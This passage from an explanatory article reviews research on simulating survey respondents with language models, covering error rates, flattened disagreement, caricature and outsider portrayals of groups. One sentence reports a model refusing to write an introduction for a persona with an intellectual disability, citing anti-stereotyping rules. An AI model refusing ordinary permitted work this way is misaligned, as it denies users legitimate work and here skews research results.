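Pew Research Center's method probably somewhat understates how accurate simulation can be. Pew notes research showing that asking a model directly for percentages is generally more accurate than adding up the answers of individual twins. It used twins anyway because separately estimated percentages may not fit together (the figures for men and women might not average to the total), and because it wanted to see where simulated respondents go wrong. A service that needs a single national figure might therefore do better with a direct estimate, but that would be a chatbot's guess at a poll result, which is harder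 to present as the views of thousands of patients.

Pew also has some stake in the outcome, since it surveys real people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) states Pew's belief that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public.

### Can a better simulation close the gap?

Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a more direct commercial interest in simulations failing. Its experiments are still useful, partly because it describes its methods in detail and has tried several ways to improve the simulations.

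*Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared the answers of 2,000 people with those of matching synthetic respondents on 52 questions. The average absolute error was 14.5 points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. On a question about personal experience of inadequate medical care, the error was 30 points. Such experiences differ a lot among people of the same age, income and party, so a demographic profile does little to help a model predict them. The 52 questions covered six topics, so the health care figure may depend on only a handful of them, but it is still a reason for caution if a health service is considering simulated polls.

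In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe the strongest simulation they could build. They drew 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology and 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every possible answer, whereas Pew's twins were each limited to one. The average error across 16 political questions was 6.6 points. The simulation was off by 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress and 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump, about as much as two real polls of 1,000 people might differ.

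This success is real but limited. Errors on the other 14 questions ranged from 4.1 points, on immigration by skilled workers, to 12.8, on how much people had heard about American military action in Venezuela. The two best results were on questions that pollsters ask constantly, so a buyer could have looked up the answers for free. The lower average doesn't show that this method beats Pew's by five points, because the two tests used different questions.

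As with the Columbia twins, simulating more people made almost no difference. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A large and a small version of GPT-5.4 did about equally well, and combining GPT with Claude barely changed the overall error.

Errors were again much larger for party groups than for the total, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. This simulation made Democrats and Republicans too moderate, whereas Pew's Republican twins were often too uniform in their support for Trump. A buyer therefore can't fix partisan errors by shrinking the differences between parties, because simulations don't always exaggerate them.

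Companies that sell twins report smaller errors. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies. But StatSocial compares its twins with published benchmarks, which could be in a model's training text. The average also means little unless we know which questions it covers, because questions like presidential approval are a much easier test than questions like the one on medical care.

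### A test on elections

Elections avoid some of these problems. Nobody knows the result in advance, so it can't be in the training text, and the benchmark is the vote count rather than another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test on 14 competitive races. The company used GPT-6 to simulate 1,000 people in each state and froze its forecasts five weeks before election day.

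The simulation missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Verasight calculated both figures as root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight. They aren't comparable with Pew's 12 points, because a margin moves twice as much as a candidate's share. If a candidate forecast to get 48% gets 52%, the share is off by four points but the margin by eight. The simulation's error therefore corresponds to about four points in each candidate's share, and the polls' error to about three.

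The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners and the polls predicted 10. The simulation leaned too Republican by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. This is modest evidence that the polls were better, since there were so few races and the counts were only preliminary.

Verasight's election simulation depended on votes and surveys of real people, so it does not show that simulation can nearly replace polling in elections. Verasight adjusted its synthetic voters to match the actual 2024 results and Pew's 2026 estimates of how many Americans identify with each party. The health service has no past referendum on chatbot records that it could adjust a simulation to match.

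### Trust in Chile

Some simulations of ordinary surveys do much better. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used a 2024 Chilean survey of 1,482 people to test four language models on 16 questions. The models were given each person's demographic profile, with and without their political leanings. The survey is a far better benchmark than most because it used a probability sample, in which blocks, households and individuals were picked at random, and interviewed people in person, with a response rate of 61.3%.

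The models did best on questions about trust in institutions such as the police, the courts and the Catholic Church, with accuracy and F1 scores above 0.90. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it predicts a particular answer) and recall (the share of people who gave that answer whom the model identifies).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers used it because accuracy alone can be misleading. If 90% of people distrust political parties, a model that predicts distrust for everyone is 90% accurate but misses everyone who trusts them.

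Scores above 0.90 are impressive, especially since they involve matching individuals' answers as well as totals. They are higher than the 79.5% rate at which the Americans in Park and colleagues' study repeated their own answers two weeks later, which suggests these questions were unusually easy to predict, perhaps because most people agreed or the profiles revealed a lot about their views. The models did less well on the state of the economy, and González-Bustamante and colleagues stress how much results varied between questions. The health service wouldn't know in advance whether its own question was easy to predict. Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting funded the research.

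### Predicting effects instead of levels

Other favourable evidence comes from experiments. In August 2026, Nature published a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues on using language models to predict the results of social-science experiments. In the team's 2024 working paper on the subject, GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in the model's training text.

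This is consistent with Pew's results, because predicting an effect is a different task from estimating how many people hold a view. A typical survey experiment randomly divides people into two groups, shows one group a message and then asks both the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' answers, so an error that is the same in both groups cancels out.

Suppose 40% of patients would let the service store their conversations, and this rises to 52% among patients who learn that the service deletes conversations after a year. A simulation gives 60% and 72%. Both figures are 20 points too high, but the 12-point difference between them is right. The service would correctly learn that promising deletion helps, but wrongly believe that most patients accept storage without the promise.

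Errors don't always cancel this way. When Pew ran its twins on GPT-5.1, 100% of them were dissatisfied with the state of the country, so no message could have raised the figure. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the sizes are right, as with Aaru's rerun of the EY study. Simulated participants can behave unlike people even when an experiment appears to work. The literature overview *synthetic respondents* lists a 2022 study by Aher and colleagues in which language models reproduced several classic experiments but showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion" that is absent in human data. Pew's overinformed twins seem to have had a similar problem.

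So the health service could reasonably use a simulation to narrow ten explanations of its storage rule to the three most promising, and then test those on patients, but it would have much weaker grounds for using the simulation to announce that most patients accept the rule.

### A different model, a different public

Pew's comparison shows that an operator's choice of model can also matter a lot. On the January survey, the average error was 11.4 points with Opus and 13.3 with GPT-5.1. Despite these similar scores, the two simulated publics often differed from each other.

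| Share who gave this answer | Real people | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the state of the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| My side has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Approve very strongly of Trump (2024 Trump voters) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

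Opus tended to give middle answers such as "somewhat", while GPT tended to give answers at the ends of the scale. Their results could also show opposite majorities. Among real Republicans and people who lean Republican, 74% had a favourable view of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Opus's simulation showed 85% with a favourable view, while GPT's showed 63% with an unfavourable one.

The two models also did well on almost entirely different questions, and Pew Research Center found no topic or type of question on which either was consistently better. Without the benchmark survey, nobody could have told which model was more accurate on a given question.

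Earlier models had the same problem. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that the same prompt gave different results over three months, as Verasight recounts. A five-point move in a real poll over that time may reflect a change in opinion, but in a simulated poll it may only mean that the supplier updated the model. Bisbee and colleagues also found that synthetic answers varied far less than those of real participants in the American National Election Studies.

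Changing the prompt can matter about as much as changing the model. When Morris and colleagues told the model to reason step by step about each person before answering, the error fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. In an earlier experiment, adding voting records, an attitude question and a newer model improved their estimate of voting intentions but worsened their estimate of Trump's approval. An operator needs answers from real people to find out which changes help.

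### When opinion moves

Polls are most useful when opinion is changing, and simulation is poorly suited to detecting change. Trump's approval among real adults fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but Pew's twins put it at 46% both times. Pew had last measured approval that high in February 2025, soon after his second term began. The twins got Democrats' views almost right but missed the decline among Republicans.

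Verasight's error on the same question was much smaller, probably partly because its data were more recent. Verasight based its synthetic respondents on real interviews conducted up to March 2026 and took the benchmark from the same pool of interviews. Pew's twins were based on attitudes people reported in 2025.

The twins were also inaccurate on new issues. Among real Republicans, 67% thought it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces while working, but only 35% of Republican twins did. About nine in ten Republican twins approved of the strikes on Iran, compared with about two thirds of real Republicans. The average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that Pew Research Center had asked before.

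Morris and colleagues tried to improve simulated answers by adding recent news to the prompt, but most answers got worse. The news briefing included an estimate of national opinion, and the synthetic respondents all moved towards that average. If a leak of chatbot conversations made patients turn against storing such conversations within a week, a simulation might therefore miss the change or apply it to everyone.

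### Socially approved answers

People often give survey answers they think others will approve of, which researchers call social desirability bias. Language models show a similar bias. Developers train them to avoid expressing prejudice, which may make them worse at reproducing the views of people who are prejudiced or hold unpopular opinions.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared simulated and real answers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies, using three models and 5,441 synthetic respondents. One question asked whether the government should increase, decrease or maintain spending to help people pay for health insurance, and the study treated "increase" as the socially approved answer. Overall, all three models gave socially approved answers more often than real respondents did.

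The researchers then tried four changes to the prompts. Rewriting questions in neutral, third-person language ("How would this respondent assess...") brought the answers closer to the human ones for two of the three models. Reversing the meaning of questions had mixed results, and telling the model to be analytical or sincere did not consistently help. Most of the improvements failed to generalise beyond the ten questions. The main exception was the third-person phrasing by itself, which reliably reduced the bias in two of the models.

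It is hard to tell how much of this bias is a tendency to give approved answers, because every approved answer the researchers could identify was also the more left-wing one. A model that leaned left would produce much the same results. The human benchmark isn't free of the bias either. If respondents hide unpopular opinions from an interviewer, a simulation that matches the survey perfectly will underreport them too.

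Yes is clearly the socially approved answer to the health service's question about training later versions of the chatbot, especially if the wording mentions helping future patients. Synthetic patients may well agree more readily than real ones would. The service could try a neutral, third-person version, but if agreement then fell from 70% to 55%, it would need to ask real patients to find out which figure was more accurate.

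## Why do simulated groups disagree less than real ones?

Pew's digital twins were almost unanimous on some questions that divided real people. Researchers use the term "flattening" when a simulation loses most of the differences within a group, such as those among Republicans or among older patients. Flattening is easy to miss because a simulation can flatten every group and still get the overall percentage exactly right.

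### Disagreement within groups and between them

Variance is a standard measure of how much answers differ. For a yes-or-no question, it is the share of people who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when opinion splits evenly. If a population consists of several groups, its variance has two parts:

total variance = average within-group variance + variance of the group averages

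Suppose half of the health service's patients have a long-term illness. Among them, 60% support storing chatbot conversations, compared with 40% of other patients. A simulation puts support at 95% among patients with a long-term illness and 5% among the others.

| | Real patients | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Support among patients with a long-term illness | 60% | 95% |
| Support among other patients | 40% | 5% |
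| Overall support | 50% | 50% |
| Average within-group variance | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Variance of the group averages | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for real patients and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for simulated ones. The real group averages are each 10 points from the overall result, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The simulated averages are 45 points away, so it is 0.45² = 0.2025. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but illness accounts for 4% of it among real patients and 81% in the simulation. A service that compared only overall support and total variance would find no error.

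### Policy choices in three countries

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) compared simulated choices with ones that real people had made on civic-participation websites. For each of 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, the study used 20 choices, each between two policy proposals. The researchers gave language models each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and had the models make the same choices in the local language. For Chile, they ran nine freely available models at three temperatures, making 27 simulations.

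The Chilean simulations matched the real person's choice between 51% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Picking the generally more popular proposal matched 68% of the time on a set of choices held back for testing.

The researchers measured disagreement with software that places people and proposals on a two-dimensional map according to people's choices. They mapped real and synthetic respondents separately, aligned the maps using the proposals, and compared how widely the people were spread. The variance of the synthetic respondents' positions was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human figure in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France, and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. The researchers also redrew the maps from 30 different starting points for each of three models in each country, and the synthetic respondents were less varied in all 270 comparisons.

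The simulated respondents' politics, however, could be easier to detect than real people's. A classifier that used map positions and basic demographics could tell left-wing from right-wing Chileans 67% of the time. For one model's synthetic respondents, it was right 93% of the time. That model matched real people's choices only 52% of the time, so its respondents were consistently left-wing or right-wing but did not closely resemble the people they stood for.

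The profiles probably explain some of this. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position, so a model had little information to tell them apart. The volunteers also weren't a representative sample, and the study didn't include the large commercial models that vendors often use.

### Half a million synthetic listeners

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, found a similar problem in musical taste, which has no obvious political stakes. They took 9,249 people from a 2012 American survey on the arts and described each to three commercial models using seven characteristics, including age, race, education and income. They generated 60 synthetic respondents per person, 554,940 in total, and asked each which of 17 kinds of music they liked.

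Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, while synthetic respondents liked 40% to 46%. Among real people, 51% liked classic rock, compared with 95% to 99% of synthetic respondents, depending on the model. The variance on that question therefore fell from 0.25 to less than 0.05.

The simulation exaggerated the differences between groups on other genres. With other characteristics held constant, white people were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to like folk music in the real survey, but 48 points more likely in the simulation. The gap between women and men on Broadway musicals grew from 11 points to 56. Some differences shrank. Women were 5 points more likely than men to like country music in the survey, but only about 1 point more likely in the simulation.

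Ma and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test them. Training chatbots to be agreeable may make them answer yes too often. The internet also contains many claims about who likes which music, such as "opera is for the elite", but much less evidence of what ordinary people listen to, so a model could learn each genre's reputation without learning how many people's tastes don't match it.

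### Why the answers converge

A profile describes a group but leaves out most of what distinguishes its members. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the model cannot tell apart people with identical demographic profiles. If 60% of them support storage, "yes" is the best guess for each person, and an operator who records the best guess each time will report 100% support.

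*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) estimated how much of the flattening comes from information missing from the profiles. It compared the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of simulated and real answers within each country, using 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. The best possible guesses from the profiles alone would keep about 31% of the human standard deviation on average. The most accurate model kept 50% overall and at least 70% in each of the five Western countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. Missing information can therefore explain a lot of flattening in general, but in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya the model missed differences that it could have predicted from the profiles.

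In principle, a low temperature reduces disagreement further. The software raises each answer's probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split stays as it is. At 0.2 it becomes 88/12, and at 0 everyone gives the more likely answer. So an operator might hope to restore the missing disagreement by raising the temperature.

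Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely helps. When Ziaei did this with the most accurate model, only 3.7% of its answers changed, and their standard deviation rose from 50% to 51% of the human figure. For a second model, it rose from 62% to 65%. This is probably because these models give nearly all the probability to one answer, and a temperature of 1 leaves a 99/1 split unchanged. Ma and colleagues also used a temperature of 1 and got near-unanimous answers. Ziaei did not test higher temperatures, which would add variety but could also add nonsense.

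The extreme probabilities probably come in large part from post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions. A chatbot usually needs to give one good answer, so there is little reason for this training to preserve the full range of answers that different people would give. Ziaei compared versions of one model from successive stages of post-training. The base model exaggerated disagreement, with answers that had 1.22 times the human standard deviation. After the first stage, in which a model learns from example responses, the figure fell by about half to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one point.

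Most other comparisons had similar results. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested a base model and its chatbot version on 200 factual questions, with ten answers to each. The base model gave about nine distinct answers per question and the chatbot fewer than four. This test measured variety in factual answers rather than in opinions, but *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that base models matched human behaviour better than post-trained ones in almost every direct comparison.

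The effect depends on the model and the survey. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), post-training brought one family of models closer to human answers on the World Values Survey but moved it further away on two other datasets. When Ku and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in their Taiwanese study, one model's answers became slightly more varied, but the other two models' answers became less varied. Safety training is only part of post-training, so this doesn't contradict Ziaei's result, but it suggests that simply using an "uncensored" model won't solve the problem.

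A simulation can remove disagreement entirely. One of Ziaei's questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. The real average in Kenya was 3.44, and answers varied widely. A government that used this simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that everyone already thought wife-beating was never justifiable.

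Finally, most simulations use one model for every respondent, so the model's habits in answering surveys affect the whole simulated population rather than one person's answers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models take a personality test as 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. One model chose the middle option 84% of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly widened any model's range of answers.

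The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated the differences between them. In these models, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six times the typical spread within each group. Psychologists consider a difference of twice the spread huge. Some of that gap is by design, since the levels were assigned as high or low, but it resembles the gap in the 95/5 simulation of patients.

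Simulated answers that vary too little don't always divide along political lines, though. When Xiao and colleagues gave the same personas 131 ethical scenarios, the personas' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in their answers. The model with the least varied answers on personality had the most varied answers on ethics. So a health service can't assume that a model that reproduces disagreement about diets will also reproduce disagreement about privacy.

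One way to increase disagreement is to combine answers from several models. Ziaei replaced about 5% of one model's answers with another's, which raised the standard deviation of the simulated answers from 51% to 62% of the human one. But the second model was right only 39% of the time on its own, compared with 58% for the first, so much of the added disagreement was probably error.

### Can better prompts restore disagreement?

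Richer profiles help if they contain the right information, and real survey answers seem more useful than additional labels. Ziaei's profiles already described each person's values, trust in others, community involvement and religion, but the answers were still too uniform. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes made the models' internal representations of different people more alike. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, synthetic respondents based on past answers were more varied on all four scales tested than those based on demographics.

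Asking the model for a distribution is more promising. Ziaei asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to state the distribution of answers to the question about wife-beating, then drew individual answers from it. This restored the spread but reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points.

Some loss of accuracy on individual answers is unavoidable, even if a simulation reproduces the group's distribution of answers perfectly. Suppose 60% of a group says yes. Guessing "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time, while drawing answers at random from the correct 60/40 split is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A buyer who chooses the simulation that matches the most individual answers may therefore choose the one with the fewest dissenters.

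One of Ziaei's attempts to train a model to be more realistic failed for the same reason. The training rewarded each answer according to how common it was among real people, so always giving the most common answer earned the highest reward. As a result, the standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 70% to 21% of the human figure.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested a much smaller change. Their original prompt gave a person's political position as a bare number, such as 3 out of 10, so they added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right. This changed 28% of the Chilean choices, 21% of the French and 22% of the Brazilian. In Chile, it also raised the correlation between the real and simulated left-right divides on the proposals from -0.44, as if the model had the scale backwards, to 0.41.

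But the people in each simulation didn't reliably become more varied. In Chile, their variance fell from 6.2% of the human figure to 1.6%. In France it rose from 10% to 28%, and in Brazil from 3% to 19%, but these gains disappeared when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Explaining the scale is clearly worthwhile, since it takes one line, but it mainly helps the model get the difference between left and right correct. It gives the model no information about why two people at the same point on the scale disagree.

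Training a model on real answers can also help, though it requires data that prompting doesn't. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model trained on an earlier round of a survey could rank new questions by how much people would disagree about them, but it still underestimated the disagreement. The health service could use such a ranking to decide which of its forty rules to ask patients about first.

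### Don't all predictions do this?

Ku and colleagues argue that flattening is partly a feature of prediction in general, because any method that makes a best guess from limited information will guess typical answers too often. In their study, the language models' answers had 67% to 85% of the standard deviation of people's answers, compared with 72% for the random forest and 38% for a simpler method that used only demographic information. Two of the three language models preserved more of the variation than the random forest did.

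This is a good reason not to treat flattening as a defect peculiar to language models. It is a weaker defence of simulated publics, because a statistician wouldn't normally present a list of best guesses as a population. To create a realistic population, they would draw answers at random from estimated probabilities, much as Kumagae and Kaneko's crude program did when it outperformed the language models.

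More varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. On the question of Taiwan's independence or unification, two of Ku and colleagues' models gave answers that were more spread out than people's own. But the language models were far less accurate than the random forest on that question, so they often assigned views to the wrong people.

### When the dissenters disappear

If the health service believed the simulation of its patients, it would probably store conversations by default only for people with a long-term illness. It would expect 50 of every 1,000 such patients to object, but 400 would. In the real figures, illness is a poor predictor of what a patient wants, so the service should ask each patient individually.

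The service would also be less likely to learn why people object. Suppose its staff read comments from ten randomly chosen patients with a long-term illness. With real patients, the chance that all ten support storage is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With simulated patients, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The staff could then easily miss, for example, a woman who has told the chatbot about injuries her husband caused and is afraid he will find the record.

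Dissenters also limit what others can claim on their behalf. A patients' charity that favours storage could cite the simulation and claim to speak for 95% of people with long-term illnesses. The 40% who disagree with the charity would have trouble challenging this claim, because the only published figures would show almost no disagreement.

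## Which groups are misrepresented, and how?

Flattening makes the members of a group too alike. A simulation can also misrepresent the group as a whole, in three ways. Suppose the health service simulates blind patients to decide whether its chatbot should read replies aloud by default. The simulation may get the average wrong, with 80% of synthetic patients in favour when only 50% of real ones are. It may produce a caricature, which exaggerates what people think is typical of the group, so that synthetic patients bring up their blindness even when asked about appointment times. Or it may produce an outsider's portrait, in which synthetic patients answer as sighted people imagine blind people would. For example, they might ask for a kinder voice, when real blind patients mostly want the chatbot to work with their existing screen-reading software.

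A simulation can match a group's average opinion but misrepresent its reasons. For example, half of the synthetic patients might favour reading aloud, just as half of real patients do, but all give reasons that sighted people would invent. A benchmark survey would miss this error unless it also asked people to explain their answers.

### Text about a group and text by it

Caricatures and outsiders' portraits can both come from the label in the prompt. A language model's training text rarely records who wrote it. If a blind woman reviews a toaster online, she probably doesn't mention that she is blind, so her review doesn't connect the words "blind person" with her taste in toasters. Those words appear mainly in text about blindness, such as news stories, charity appeals, medical advice and blind people's own accounts. Sighted people write much of this. A model told to speak as a blind person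 therefore draws on this text, whoever wrote it, and is likely to bring up blindness.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* and test it with 3,200 human participants. They quote a simulated answer about immigration in which a respondent with impaired vision mentions being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

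The study, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025, covers 16 identities in the United States:

- Black, white and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, white women and white men
- baby boomers, millennials and Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorders, people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities

For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) each gave 100 answers when instructed to "speak from the perspective of" a person with that identity living in America.

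Everyone answered in their own words. One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, and others were about political issues on which the groups differ, such as gun regulation. A third set involved judging whether messages were offensive or rewriting complaints more positively.

The researchers compared the answers using software that measures how similar texts are in meaning. For each simulated answer, they found the most similar answer by a member and the most similar by an outsider, then checked which was closer on average. They first deleted phrases such as "as a woman", because those would have made the comparison trivial. They also used five other measures, including shared words and ratings on a five-point scale. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question about daily life and 48 across the two political questions.

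On daily life, the models were significantly closer to outsiders than to members in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On politics, they were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The judging and rewriting tasks showed no such effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the worst-portrayed groups are those whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. For example, white Americans seldom mention being white, while other people do.

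The simulated non-binary respondents tended to complain that people ignored their pronouns. Real respondents gave more varied accounts, including one from a transmasculine participant who uses both "he" and "they".

This is good evidence that models sometimes portray groups as outsiders do, but weaker evidence of how often. The six measures overlap, so the 48 comparisons behind the 27-out-of-48 result aren't independent. In many cases, the answers of group members and outsiders didn't differ significantly, so it hardly matters which the model was closer to. Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One of the researchers read several sets of answers and estimated that chatbots wrote 8 of the 100 outsiders' answers about being a woman and none of the women's own. For answers about being non-binary, the estimates were 6 for outsiders and 2 for non-binary people. Even a few chatbot-written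 answers could distort a measure that looks for the nearest match, because a model's answers will naturally be close to them.

### A history of others speaking

On the question about daily life, the models misportrayed White people most consistently, yet Wang and colleagues don't consider them the most harmed. They argue that the harm depends on whether outsiders have a history of speaking for the group. Parents and carers, for instance, have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people, although people who are used to being blind behave differently. A simulation that repeats the outsiders' view continues this practice and removes a chance for the group's members to correct that view.

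A wrong answer about any group, including white people, leads to a bad rule, but the argument is that it does further harm to groups whose own accounts decision-makers have often ignored. Wang and colleagues think this further harm is greatest when only a member of the group could know the answer, such as what it is like to be blind. They find simulation easier to justify for labelling offensive messages, where the effects they measured were also smallest.

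*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites research finding that BERT, an older language model, tended to link disability with negative stereotypes and to treat it as a problem with the body. A simulated patient with this bias would probably ask the health service for treatment, when a real disabled patient might ask for a chatbot that waits longer for a reply.

Safety training doesn't always prevent misrepresentation. Xiao and colleagues report that one of their models sometimes refused to write an introduction for a persona with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. If an operator discards failed outputs, this precaution against caricature removes those personas from the simulated public.

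*NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool that helps designers consider how people with different ways of thinking might use an interface. Its language model generates assumptions about use, which the designer can read and edit, rather than testimony from an imaginary user. The tool shows how these assumptions affect a fixed task. The health service could use something similar to notice that its chatbot requires patients to remember a lot, then ask them whether this is a problem.

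### How to measure a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the standard measure of caricature in language-model simulations. In the study, GPT-4 wrote online comments and interview answers as 15 personas, including "a person" with no further description. For example, on the topic of computers and electronics, it wrote about computers as "a person" but mostly about identity and activism as a non-binary person.

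The first of the measure's two parts, individuation, is whether software can distinguish the persona's texts from those of the plain "person". If it does no better than chance, the persona can't be a caricature. But a detectable difference may be reasonable, since groups do differ in their opinions.

Exaggeration is whether the persona crowds out the topic. It requires three sets of texts: the persona on the topic, the plain "person" on the topic, and the persona with no topic at all. Cheng and colleagues find the words that best distinguish the last two sets and use them to draw a line from "typical of the topic" to "typical of the persona". Each set gets an average position on this line, and then:

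exaggeration = (persona on topic − plain person on topic) ÷ (persona with no topic − plain person on topic)

Suppose the plain person's comments on computers are at −0.2, the non-binary persona's texts with no topic are at 0.3, and its comments on computers are at 0.2. The persona's comments on computers are 0.4 above the plain person's, and its texts with no topic are 0.5 above them, so the exaggeration score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This means the persona's comments read much more like a self-description than like remarks about computers. A score of 0 would mean they read like the plain person's.

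In the online comments, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and "health" produced the most. The health service should therefore ask synthetic patients specific questions, such as whether the chatbot should delete conversations after a year, rather than what they think about healthcare.

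However, a low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, but when it was given no topic, it wrote things like a happy review of a vacuum cleaner. That stereotype was already in the baseline, so the measure couldn't detect it. The measure also compares the model's responses only with each other, not with what real people say. If real non-binary people often mention their identity when they discuss healthcare, a faithful simulation could get a high score.

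It is harder to say whether newer models caricature less. *Shachi* (2025) reused the measure, but on GPT-3.5, which is older than the model Cheng and colleagues tested. Comparisons with real people are more informative. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 inflated the hostility between racial groups and between parties about sevenfold. Ma and colleagues tested three models from 2025, which exaggerated the gap between women's and men's liking for Broadway musicals about fivefold. The two studies cover different subjects, so their figures don't show a trend, but exaggeration clearly didn't disappear after GPT-4.

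### Subgroups in Singapore

Most research on misrepresented groups is American. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used World Values Survey responses from 2,012 people in Singapore, which has large Chinese, Malay and Indian populations and several major religions. They defined 98 groups, such as Malays aged 35 to 44, and asked models to predict each group's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

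GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on the 48 groups held back for testing, while seven smaller, freely available models averaged 45%. The smaller models were most accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian. The table shows their average accuracy for some of the groups, before and after fine-tuning on real answers from the other 50 groups.

| Group | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
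|---|---|---|
| Malay, 35–44 | 38.1% | 56.9% |
| Malay, 55–64 | 39.7% | 55.2% |
| Indian, 35–44 | 40.7% | 60.7% |
| Chinese, 65 and over | 44.8% | 62.3% |
| Chinese, 16–24 | 48.9% | 65.3% |
| Indian Hindu | 44.3% | 66.9% |
| Chinese Protestant | 49.4% | 67.0% |

Fine-tuning improved the simulation of every group in the table. Indian Hindus almost caught up with Chinese Protestants, but Malays aged 55 to 64 started near the bottom and gained the least of any age and ethnic group.

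Tan and colleagues also measured the size of the prediction errors, as a share of the answer scale, and conclude that fine-tuning widened the gap between groups. For the age and ethnic groups, the gap widened only in relative terms. Errors for these groups ranged from 23.2% to 31.3% before fine-tuning and from 14.5% to 21.5% afterwards, so the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 8.1 to 7.0 percentage points but grew from 26% to 33% of the worst group's error. Fine-tuning made predictions for older Malays more accurate, although errors for other groups fell proportionally more.

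The test measures only whether a model can predict the most common answer in each group, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can represent the people who disagree with that answer. On 49 of the 214 questions, the most common answer was the same in every group, so a model could get these right without any information about how the groups differ. The study also excluded groups with fewer than 30 respondents to a question, which are the ones a buyer would most want to simulate.

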